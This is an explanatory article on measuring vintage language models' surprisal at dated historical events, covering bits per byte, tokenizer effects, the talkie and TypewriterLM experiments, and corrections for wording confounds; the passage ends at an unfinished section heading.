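# Measuring what a language model knows and expects by its surprise at dated historical events

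## How a language model's surprise is computed

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its surprise at a sentence is a number that rises as the probability of the sentence falls. Sentences usually score higher the less they resemble the model's training data. Researchers have begun to apply this measure to history by training a model only on text from before a chosen date, then computing its surprise at short descriptions of events from before and after that date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie* with a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930, and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did it in *A Language Model from 1913* with one whose text stops in 1913.

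### From the next token to a whole sentence

A language model's basic task is to predict what comes next in a text. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", which is likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear" and very unlikely to continue with "refrigerator". At this point, the model gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

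Current models process text as tokens, which are often whole common words and otherwise fragments of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between models. Luo and colleagues built theirs from their own historical corpus, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, to keep modern vocabulary out. A word that was common in the nineteenth century will often be a single token in their tokenizer, while a word coined in the 1950s has to be assembled from several.

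The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule of probability. One takes the probability of the first token, multiplies it by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁, w₂, ..., wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × ... × P(wₙ | w₁, ..., wₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin work through this calculation for "I want English food", using 9,332 questions that people had asked a restaurant information system in Berkeley. They use a simple bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it. Large modern models use far more of the preceding text but multiply the probabilities in the same way. The first three columns below give Jurafsky and Martin's figures, and the last converts each probability into bits.

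| Word | Preceding word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (start of sentence) | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| want | I | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| English | want | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| food | English | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (end of sentence) | food | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Whole sentence | | 0.000031 | 15.0 |

The quantity in the last column is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P

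Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A certain outcome has a surprisal of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. The surprisals of successive tokens can be added because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this is also practical, since the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store, while a sum of logarithms stays at a manageable size.

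Some words can add much more to such a sum than others. Almost ten of the fifteen bits above come from one word, "English" after "want", because the people in Berkeley seldom asked for English food. Human readers also find some parts of a text much harder to predict than others. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the right letter after every mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and most of the mistakes fell at the beginnings of words and syllables, where several continuations were still possible. Shannon estimated from experiments like this that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader has up to a hundred letters of context.

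### Scoring a given text

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their widely used evaluation software scores a text. The software runs the text through the model once, without asking it a question or having it generate anything. This gives the model's probabilities for the next token at every position. The software then takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually appears in the text, and adds these log-probabilities together. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text, and reversing its sign gives the negative log-likelihood, which is the total surprisal. Most software uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat rather than the bit. One nat is 1/ln 2 bits, or about 1.44 bits.

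The procedure needs access to the model's probabilities, which Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services do not provide. The scored text can follow a prefix that does not count towards the score. Luo and colleagues begin with "What do you think about the following event:", then give the event description and a phrase stating the year. The prefix affects the probabilities of everything after it, but only the description and the year phrase count towards the sum. Because the year comes last, the model processes the description without a stated date.

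With most tokenizers, a prefix and description tokenized separately may not produce the same tokens as when they are tokenized together, so a space at the end of the prefix can change the tokens that follow. Biderman and colleagues deal with this by moving the space into the scored text.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

A long description collects more surprisal than a short one merely because it has more tokens, so a fair comparison has to divide by length. The traditional way is perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

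perplexity = exp(negative log-likelihood in nats / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 25 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely tokens. Bits per byte (BPB) divides by the length of the text in bytes instead:

BPB = (negative log-likelihood in nats) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Computers store text in bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an ordinary English letter, a digit or a space takes one byte, and an accented letter takes two.

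As an illustration, suppose a model gives the 60-byte description "Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, first artificial satellite." a negative log-likelihood of 58.2 nats. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 84 bits of surprisal, and dividing that by 60 gives 1.4 bits per byte. The corresponding probability, roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁶, is the probability of this exact string among all the strings the model could have produced, not the probability that the satellite launch happened. Even a sentence about something entirely certain would have a tiny probability, because there are so many other sentences the model could have produced.

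If one tokenizer splits the same description into 15 tokens and another splits it into 18, but the total surprisal is 58.2 nats with both, the perplexity is about 48 with the first and about 25 with the second, even though the text as a whole is predicted equally well. Bits per byte is 1.4 in both cases because the number of bytes in the text doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes a worse distortion, which occurs with a script that is absent from the model's training data. The tokenizer breaks words in that script into very small pieces, sometimes single bytes. This raises the number of tokens and lowers the average surprise per token, so the perplexity looks better than it should for a language the model doesn't know. Historical models can have a milder form of this problem, since a tokenizer built on old books may need several tokens for a recent word that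 a modern tokenizer represents with one.

*The Pile* (2021), which presents a large collection of text for training language models, measures surprise per byte rather than per character because Unicode, the standard that covers the world's scripts, leaves it ambiguous what counts as one character. On its test texts, the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 1.23 bits per byte, and the largest version of the later GPT-3 scored 0.72. The GPT-2 tokenizer produced about 0.293 tokens per byte on the collection, so an average token covered a little over three bytes. The bits-per-byte scores are averages over whole documents, where earlier sentences help the model predict later ones. An isolated event description lacks that context, so a higher score for it would not be a cause for concern.

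The byte count must also match the text that the software scored. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, gives the example of a document that is too long for the model. If the software scores only the opening but divides by the length of the whole document, the result is too low.

Many papers call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer, and Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that this is wrong. They write the measure as a product:

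bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the bits per token for an untrained model, which spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. These effects don't cancel, so untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens, differ by 0.88 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can meet three desirable conditions at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie whatever their tokenizer. Bits per byte meets the first two.

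This bias is tolerable in the study of dated events because a single model uses the same tokenizer for every decade. It matters more when someone compares two models' scores and draws a conclusion from which is higher. The gap of 0.88 comes from untrained models, so it cannot be used to correct the scores of trained ones.

### Models that stop at a date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text is meant to be in its training data. Its effective cutoff, the date up to which it behaves as if it had read about a subject, can be different. Vintage models are language models trained only on historical text, and they are built to have an early cutoff. Levine and colleagues, who take the term from Owain Evans, trained a vintage model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable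 numbers that training sets. Its cutoff is 31 December 1930 because works up to then are in the public domain in the United States. TypewriterLM, the model of Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of about 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in the Harvard Library.

Training a model from scratch on old text keeps later history out of its probabilities, to the extent that the documents are dated correctly. Telling a modern model to answer as if the year were 1913 would take much less compute, but its training data already includes the later history, and the instruction does not remove the traces of that history from its probabilities. Any foresight the model shows may therefore be memorized hindsight, a fault that Luo and colleagues, following earlier work, call lookahead bias.

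Both vintage models exist in two forms. A base model is trained on the corpus and only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on examples of requests and suitable responses so that it answers. This second stage is a risk for a vintage model because ready-made examples are modern. Levine and colleagues therefore drew their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. In later rounds, however, they used Claude, a current model from Anthropic, to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically, and a smaller version produced listicles after the process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting the responses in their examples to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function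 words such as "the" and "this".

Instruction tuning changes a model's probabilities, and therefore its surprise scores. A base model's score reflects its corpus and what the model learned from it. An instruction-tuned model's score also reflects the tuning examples, which may have introduced present-day information if a modern system helped produce them. Computing a surprise score does not require the model to answer anything, so a base model is usually sufficient, and it avoids the influence of the tuning examples.

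### Knowing and expecting

The question is what the surprise of a model fixed at one date, when given descriptions of later events, shows about what the model knew and what it expected. Here, a model knows that an event happened if its training data contained an account of the event and that account affected the model's probabilities. A model expects an event if text from before the event is enough to make a description of it relatively probable, without any account of the event itself.

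Low surprise at the sentence "Roosevelt is president" does not by itself show whether a model knows of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency or only expects it. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a model trained on that year's newspapers might reasonably expect, with some probability, that he would be in the White House in 1936. But when Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Roosevelt and listed laws from his first years in office, including the Agricultural Adjustment Act. No newspaper from 1930 could have contained the names of those laws, and Levine and colleagues attributed the answer to later documents that their filters had missed.

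## The surprise curve: fixed-date models scored on dated events

The surprise score of a single event description depends partly on its names and phrasing, so one score is weak evidence of where a model's knowledge ends. Averaging the scores of many descriptions reduces some of this variation. A surprise curve plots this average against the events' date. If the training data contains little text from after the cutoff, the curve should be higher after the cutoff than before it.

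Levine and colleagues published a surprise curve for talkie in April 2026, and Luo and colleagues published curves for TypewriterLM and other models in June. Both groups took their event descriptions from modern sources. Recent editors wrote the sentences about both the 1850s and the 1990s, so the date of the event changes along the curve while the date of writing stays roughly the same.

Levine and colleagues credit the idea to research at Calcifer Computing on temporal language models, which learn how language changes over time. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) describe TLM-1, one such model trained on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Each training text began with a token for its year, so they could compare a word's probability in different years. They did not score historical events with it.

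Duderstadt and Helm's results illustrate why a date label is a weak substitute for a real cutoff. When they left a blank in "President ... made a speech today", the model's most probable word was "Obama" whatever the year. They suspect that the cause was an imbalance in their training texts or the modern model they started from. To recover the right president for each term, they had to weight the four most likely names equally and then calculate how strongly each name indicated the given year.

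### Talkie and the *New York Times* events

Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 event descriptions from "On This Day", a *New York Times* feature about past events. They calculated talkie's surprise at each description in bits per byte and averaged the scores by decade. The curve starts with the decade 1841–1850 and covers ninety years before the cutoff at the end of 1930 and at least eighty years after it.

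Each average has a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much the average could plausibly differ with another sample of events from the same decade. Each decade would have somewhat under 300 descriptions if they were spread evenly, but the counts probably vary, and decades with fewer descriptions will tend to have wider intervals.

Average surprise rises after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues describe the increase as particularly pronounced in the 1950s and 1960s, followed by a plateau. The Decoder's news article *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes surprise as peaking in those decades before leveling off. A peak would suggest that surprise later fell, whereas on a plateau, events of the 1990s are about as surprising as those of the 1970s.

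The curve stops rising about forty years after the cutoff. This plateau is notable because Levine and colleagues want to measure how a model's forecasting ability declines for more distant events, and one might expect a steady decline to keep the curve rising.

Levine and colleagues call the chart an early attempt. They do not state whether a prefix or a date accompanied the descriptions, or whether they scored the base model or the instruction-tuned one. They also show no second model for comparison, although they had trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but on text from the web. They compared the two models only on standard benchmarks. Scoring the twin on the same 5,000 descriptions would help show how much of the rise after 1930 comes from the descriptions themselves.

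The twin is public, so other researchers could make this comparison, but they would probably have to collect the descriptions again. At the end of May 2026, the talkie page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, listed three models and no public datasets.

### TypewriterLM and HISTORY-EVENT

Luo and colleagues built their own dataset, HISTORY-EVENT, from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries, which they collected in May 2026. It contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, each with a year and a short description. Typical descriptions are "New Deal begins in America" and "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA".

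The events are concentrated in recent times. For a separate test of whether models could recall the events, Luo and colleagues kept 1,744 of them. Of these, 394 date from 1875 or earlier, 325 from 1876 to 1930, and 1,025 from after 1930. That is about 22 events per decade in the earliest period and 108 per decade in the latest. The full dataset is about a third larger. If its events are distributed similarly, the averages for early decades are much less certain than those for recent ones, and for a model with an early cutoff, the part of the curve before the cutoff is based on relatively few events.

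The full template that Luo and colleagues used for scoring is:

*What do you think about the following event: [description]. This took place in [year].*

Only the text after the colon counts towards the score, and the year sentence can make up a large part of that text. "New Deal begins in America" is 26 bytes long, and the full stop, space and year sentence add another 26. The words "This took place in" are the same for every event, so they probably add a similar amount to the score in every decade and shrink the differences between decades. The year can widen those differences, because "1933" seldom appears as the date of a past event in text from before 1914, and a model trained on that text will probably give it a low probability after almost any description. Some of the rise after the cutoff could therefore come from the year alone. Luo and colleagues do not report separate scores for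 the description and the year, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A smaller complication is that 196 of the 2,344 descriptions already contain a year. Luo and colleagues removed these from the recall test so that a model could not copy the answer from the question, but they don't mention removing them for the surprise scores. A year in the description could make the year at the end easier to predict.

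Luo and colleagues plotted average surprise by decade for three vintage models and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a modern instruction-tuned model from Meta. The vintage curves have similar shapes. Each begins to rise around its model's cutoff, sometimes shortly before, and is higher overall afterwards. Llama's curve is nearly flat and falls slightly for recent periods. They think it likely falls because Llama's training data contains more modern than historical text.

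Every model received the same descriptions, but the vintage models' curves start to rise at different dates, which suggests that the rise is related to each model's training data. If descriptions of twentieth-century events were simply harder to predict, the vintage curves would all start to rise at the same date, and Llama's curve would rise with them.

### Scores before and after each cutoff

Luo and colleagues also averaged the scores of all events before and after each model's cutoff separately, for TypewriterLM, talkie and three other vintage models. TimeCapsuleLLM is a model of London English from 1800 to 1875, Mr. Chatterbox uses British texts from 1837 to 1899, and GPT-1900 uses English text from before 1900. Where they scored both a base and a tuned form of a model, the table gives the figures for the base form.

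| Model | Parameters (billions) | Cutoff | Bits per byte before cutoff | Bits per byte after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

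Average surprise is higher after the cutoff for every model. For talkie, the increase is 0.467 bits per byte. Over a scored text of 60 bytes, that adds up to 28 bits, which corresponds to a probability about 270 million times lower.

Llama has the highest ratio in the table, 1.42, even though its curve is nearly flat. Both can be true because almost all the events in the dataset happened before Llama's 2023 cutoff. Only 38 came after it, so this ratio is a much weaker result than the others. Still, it suggests that the rise could also occur in a modern model with a recent cutoff.

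Each model's cutoff divides the events differently, so the ratios don't rank the models by how well they keep to their cutoffs. TimeCapsuleLLM's later group begins in 1876 and includes events in talkie's earlier group. The training data also affects the ratio. TimeCapsuleLLM's corpus begins in 1800 and comes from London, while the events begin in 1700 and cover much more of the world. Many events before its cutoff may therefore be poorly covered in its training data, which would raise its average surprise for the earlier group and lower the ratio. The model's small size is unlikely to fully explain its low ratio, since Mr. Chatterbox is even smaller and has a ratio of 1.35.

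Instruction tuning can change the scores a lot without changing the ratio much. Luo and colleagues tuned one version of TypewriterLM from the base model with fifteen passes over 1,030 examples. This raised its average from 1.235 to 1.958 before the cutoff and from 1.604 to 2.540 after it, but the ratio between them stayed at 1.30. A second version, tuned with one pass over 287,860 examples, scored 1.227 and 1.616, almost the same as the base model. Tuning raised talkie's averages to 1.320 and 1.870, a ratio of 1.42.

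The height of a curve is a poor guide to historical knowledge when the models have been tuned differently. Llama's lower scores alone do not show that it knows the events better than TypewriterLM does, because the two models differ in size, training data and tuning. The shape of a curve is more useful because the same model produces every point on it.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the vintage models generally lack knowledge from after their cutoffs, but that surprise scores alone cannot rule out leakage, so they added the recall test.

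### The two experiments compared

The designs differ in several ways that affect how far their results can be compared.

| | Levine and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event source | Nearly 5,000 descriptions from "On This Day" in the *New York Times* | 2,344 events from Wikipedia's century timelines |
| Period | From the 1840s into the twenty-first century | 1700 to 2025 |
| Scored text | Event description, with no prefix or year phrase mentioned | Event description and year sentence, after an unscored question |
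| Vintage models | talkie | TypewriterLM, talkie and three others |
| Baseline | None | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Binning | Averages by decade, with 95% intervals | Averages by decade, and averages before and after each cutoff |
| Result | Rise after 1930, most marked in the 1950s and 1960s, then a plateau | Rise around each vintage model's cutoff; Llama nearly flat |

Talkie is in both experiments, which use different event lists, and its surprise is higher after 1930 in each. The rise is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the events the *New York Times* chose, although Wikipedia's editors also chose their events with knowledge of what came later. The exact values aren't comparable, because Luo and colleagues included the year sentence in the score.

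The evidence is weaker for two finer details of the talkie curve, the particularly strong increase in the 1950s and 1960s and the plateau after it. Luo and colleagues report a higher level of surprise after the cutoff but describe neither detail. Their average for talkie after 1930 combines 95 years of events in a single number, so it can't confirm either one. So far, the evidence for both comes from one list of events and one model.

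### Later measurements

A larger model with the same cutoff would help show whether surprise at later events falls as models improve. When Levine and colleagues published their chart, they were already training a model that they expected to match GPT-3 and hoped to release in the summer of 2026. In late June, the talkie collection on Hugging Face still contained only the 13-billion-parameter models. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. No larger version or new surprise curve seems to have appeared by then.

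Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, extended the measurement to Classical Chinese, scoring a model on histories arranged by year. The model's surprise rose gradually relative to a modern model's, and the rise began before the intended cutoff of 1840.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918, the largest with 349 million parameters, and compared their surprise at old and new vocabulary instead of at dated events. He chose fourteen terms from the period and fourteen from after 1918, and wrote a sentence in period style for each. The largest model averaged 0.886 bits per byte on the period terms and 3.947 on the later ones. Bielik, a modern Polish model with about 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 1.390 and 1.263, so its surprise was slightly lower on the later terms.

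Kocur had used some of the test's later terms to remove modern documents from his corpus, so high surprise at those terms partly reflected the filter. He repeated the test with fourteen terms he had never used as filters, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and helicopter. The largest model averaged 3.997 bits per byte on these, almost the same as before. This is good evidence that the model lacks later vocabulary, but it does not produce a curve by date.

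Kocur came closer to scoring events by testing his models on eight prompts whose natural continuation was a fact from after 1918. His largest model averaged 2.58 bits per byte on the correct continuations, compared with 0.19 for Bielik. When the model continued the prompts freely, it often replaced the later event with something similar from its own period. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapsing. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as dynastic. Eight prompts are too few to show how surprise changes with the date of an event.

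Researchers could use Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models, to check more directly whether the rise in surprise moves with the cutoff. The models all have 4 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. The vintage models that Luo and colleagues compared differ in size and training corpus as well as in cutoff. Luo and colleagues did not score the Ranke models, and there does not appear to be a published surprise curve for them.

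## Separating the event from the words that describe it

A surprise score depends on the wording of a description, so two accurate texts about the same event can have very different scores. An odd phrase repeated in every description would raise the whole surprise curve without changing its shape, but some features of wording change with the date of the event. If later events need newer words and less familiar names, the curve can rise after the cutoff even when those events are no less probable than the earlier ones.

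### Two parts of one score

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, analyse what a model's probabilities reveal about grammar. In their account, a writer has a message to convey and then puts it into words. The probability of a sentence is a sum over all the messages that could lie behind it. Each message contributes its own probability multiplied by the probability of the sentence given that message. (Their formula also allows for grammatical errors.) If a description can refer to only one event, the sum has a single term:

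P(text) = P(event) × P(text | event)

Taking negative logarithms gives

surprisal(text) = −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(text | event)

The score is therefore the improbability of the event plus the improbability of these particular words given the event.

Many descriptions fit more than one event, and then the split is only approximate. The rules of conditional probability give an exact version with one more term:

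surprisal(text) = −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(text | event) + log₂ P(event | text)

The extra term is zero if the text identifies the event with certainty, and negative otherwise. "War breaks out in the Balkans" could refer to several wars. If there are four, all equally probable and equally likely to be described by that sentence, P(event | text) is 1/4, and the sentence's surprisal is 2 bits lower than the simpler formula gives. A vague description tends to have lower surprisal because the probabilities of all the events it fits add up.

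A language model learns only from text, so P(event) is the probability that a text reports the event at this point. That depends both on how likely the event is to happen and on what writers find worth reporting.

The boundary between event and wording is partly a matter of choice. "Soviet Union launches a satellite weighing 84 kilograms" could be a wordier description of the Sputnik launch or a description of a more specific event. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every choice of wording as part of the message. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" then express different messages, and a grammatical sentence has a probability of 1 given its message. This convention suits a study of grammar, which aims to isolate errors, but a study of events needs to treat the two sentences about Sam as different wordings of the same event.

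In real models, a sentence's surprisal depends on both what it says and how it is worded. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2's surprisal was higher for "The moons emerge" than for the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People write about a single moon far more often than about several, and this outweighed the grammatical error.

### The size of a wording effect

Suppose two 100-byte descriptions have equally probable wording given their events, but one event is 1,024 times less probable than the other. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the description of the less probable event has 10 more bits of surprisal, or 0.1 more bits per byte.

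One unfamiliar name can add as much. If a well-known surname would have a surprisal of 6 bits and an obscure one in the same position would have 16, the difference is again 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per byte. We cannot tell from the score alone which of the two caused the increase.

Ten bits of surprisal is ordinary for a single word. In *Modeling Diachronic Change in English Scientific Writing over 300+ Years* (2024), Steuer, Krielke and colleagues trained small models on the Royal Society of London's publications from 1665 to 1996 and averaged the surprisal of different word classes by decade. Nouns and adjectives averaged between 7.5 and 12 bits, and function words such as "which" and "and" between 3 and 5. These figures come from words in the middle of scientific papers, so they are only a rough guide to isolated event descriptions.

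Talkie's surprise rises by 0.467 bits per byte after its cutoff, which is about 47 bits over 100 bytes of text. Four or five words that each added 10 bits would be enough to produce that rise.

### New words and names

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Time Machine GPT* of how strongly a model's perplexity on a single word can depend on its training cutoff. They trained twelve small models on news and Wikipedia text, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, and calculated each model's perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" with no preceding text. Perplexity was very high for the models from before the pandemic and very low for the later ones.

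These scores involve no event. A sentence containing "COVID-19" would probably have high surprisal under the 2018 model whether it reported a pandemic or an increase in sales of cough medicine. A word need not be new to have high surprisal, as the result for "coronavirus" shows. Virologists had used that word for decades, but it was rare in the news.

A new word's surprisal can fall quickly once writers adopt it. Steuer and colleagues found that the surprisal of nouns peaked in the 1790s, when chemists were replacing the old phlogiston theory of combustion. The new chemical terms had relatively high surprisal at first, but it fell sharply in the following decade as they became more frequent. The surprisal of "oxygen" later rose again, although the word did not become less frequent until the 1960s. Steuer and colleagues suggest that scientists were using it in more varied contexts. A rise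 in surprisal can therefore reflect a change in usage even when both the word and the thing it names are old.

Names have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because few sentences are about someone called Cordelia. Descriptions of events after the cutoff contain more unfamiliar names. If a model is trained on text up to 1930, its training data includes "Roosevelt" many times, because of Theodore Roosevelt, but "Khrushchev" very rarely.

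Drinkall and colleagues also measured perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who came to power between 2013 and 2020. For comparison, they further trained the 2022 model on text from each earlier year. Well before the leaders took office, these adapted models had lower perplexity on the names than models trained only on text from the time. This was because the adapted models had already been trained on later text containing the names, whichever year they were meant to represent.

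### Level of detail

Adding detail to a description can never reduce its total surprisal, because every extra token adds zero or more bits. But it can easily reduce bits per byte. In the earlier illustration, "Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, first artificial satellite." had a surprisal of 84 bits over 60 bytes, or 1.4 bits per byte. If an editor adds ", into orbit around the Earth" before the full stop, the text grows by 29 bytes but might gain only 14 bits, since the phrase is fairly predictable after "satellite". The total is then 98 bits over 89 bytes, or 1.1 bits per byte. The score has fallen by 0.3 bits per byte even though the event is the same. A thousandfold difference in the event's probability would change the score of a 100-byte text by only about 0.1 bits per byte.

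Extra detail can also increase surprise. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) used GPT-3 to score possible endings for "The bar closed because". The log-probability was about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and about −20 for "it was 3:30AM". If these are natural logarithms, the second ending was about 55 times less probable, a difference of nearly 6 bits, although both are equally good reasons for a bar to close.

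Editors may describe recent events more specifically, or assume that readers need less explanation of them. Either habit could change the shape of a surprise curve. If descriptions were equally detailed for every decade, the detail would only raise the curve's average level.

### Modern style

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of style with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short everyday scene. They used keywords to remove items that required knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 of the 10,042 items. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite items in the prose style of the 1800s while keeping the subject and difficulty similar. For example, "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 items.

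| Model | Original accuracy (%) | After topic filtering (%) | After rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics made little difference, except for a small gain for talkie. Rewriting had a larger effect on the other models. It raised the accuracy of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by almost four percentage points, but lowered accuracy for the two modern models, by 7 points for GPT-2 XL and 12 for Qwen3-4B. Talkie's gain from rewriting was not statistically significant.

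The test measures accuracy, so its results can't be converted into bits per byte. The rewriting also changed more than style, since "hearth" is an old-fashioned word but also names a particular object. Still, the opposite effects on old and modern models are good evidence that the style of a text can help one model and hinder another.

The descriptions are in modern prose for every decade, so their style probably affects the level of a surprise curve more than its shape. Modern style is therefore unlikely to explain why the vintage models' curves begin to rise around their cutoffs.

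### The year in the scored text

The year at the end of Luo and colleagues' template, such as "1957", can raise a vintage model's surprise regardless of the event. This wording effect is the most troublesome because the year is also the curve's horizontal axis.

By a rough calculation, the year in a short description could account for about half of the rise in TypewriterLM's average score after its cutoff, which was 0.369 bits per byte. The scored text for "New Deal begins in America" is 52 bytes long, so if a year after the cutoff adds 10 bits more than an earlier year would, the score rises by about 0.19 bits per byte. The 10 bits are an assumption, and the real figure could be much smaller or larger.

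The software already calculates a probability for every token, so researchers could report the surprisal of the description and of the year separately without running the model again. A curve based on the description alone would show how much of the rise remains without the year, though the description may still contain other clues to the date, such as "Soviet Union" or "Sputnik".

### Changing one detail

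Comparing a minimal pair, two texts that differ in a single detail, gives the most control over wording. Hu and colleagues tested the method on about 280,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as expected if most of the score came from the message they share. The correlation generally weakened as the sentences' meanings diverged.

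The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in about 80% of the pairs. Hu and colleagues also mixed the English sentences together and tried several scores, including some that corrected for length or word frequency. None of these ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time. The scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped because the sentences were about different things.

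Grammar researchers compare different ways of expressing the same message, whereas studying events requires describing different events in words that are as similar as possible. "Roosevelt defeats Hoover" and "Hoover defeats Roosevelt" contain the same words and have the same length, so a rarer name in one description could not explain a difference between talkie's scores. Replacing "Soviet Union" with "United States" in the Sputnik description would be a weaker test because one name is more common than the other in text from before 1931.

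Even the reversed pair has some bias. Hoover won the 1928 election and was president in 1930, so talkie's training data probably contains phrases very similar to "Hoover defeats". This would lower the surprisal of the second sentence regardless of what 1930 newspapers implied about the next election. A minimal pair also compares only two possibilities, and both could be very improbable. Many events, such as the discovery of penicillin, have no obvious counterpart that uses the same words.

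### Subtracting the score of a neutral frame

If an expression is improbable everywhere, one can estimate this by scoring it in a context that reveals little about the event and then subtracting the result. Holtzman and colleagues developed such a correction for multiple-choice questions. They score an answer after the question and again after a short neutral phrase:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral phrase)

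GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM" as an ending for "The bar closed because". But "it was crowded" is also more probable after "because" alone. Subtracting each ending's log-probability after "because" alone put the correct ending, "it was 3 AM", first.

The choice of neutral phrase matters. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates without context varied wildly because the models had not learned to assign probabilities to isolated fragments, so they used a phrase from the same kind of text. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions.

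The method works well for the year of an event. One could measure the surprisal of "1957" after the Sputnik description and "This took place in", then subtract its surprisal after "Something happened. This took place in". The subtraction would largely remove the effect of how rare "1957" is in general and leave the effect of the description.

Using this correction on a whole event description is riskier, because the score in the neutral context already reflects how improbable the event is. Subtracting that score removes part of what one wants to measure. A similar problem may explain why the correction lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues think that HellaSwag depends mainly on whether an ending makes sense in itself, and the correction discards much of that information. Likewise, when an event description is isolated, it contains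 nearly all the information about the event.

A related correction, which Hu and colleagues also tested, subtracts the log-frequency of each token and averages the result:

corrected score = average of [log P(token | preceding text) − log P(token)]

Correcting for word frequency reduces the effect of rare words but not of unusual combinations. A writer in 1913 could have used both "artificial" and "satellite", but "artificial satellite" would have been a very unusual phrase. If a word never appears in the historical corpus, its frequency is zero and the logarithm of that frequency is undefined. The researcher then has to assign the word some small frequency, and the corrected score depends on that choice.

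### Scoring only the informative words

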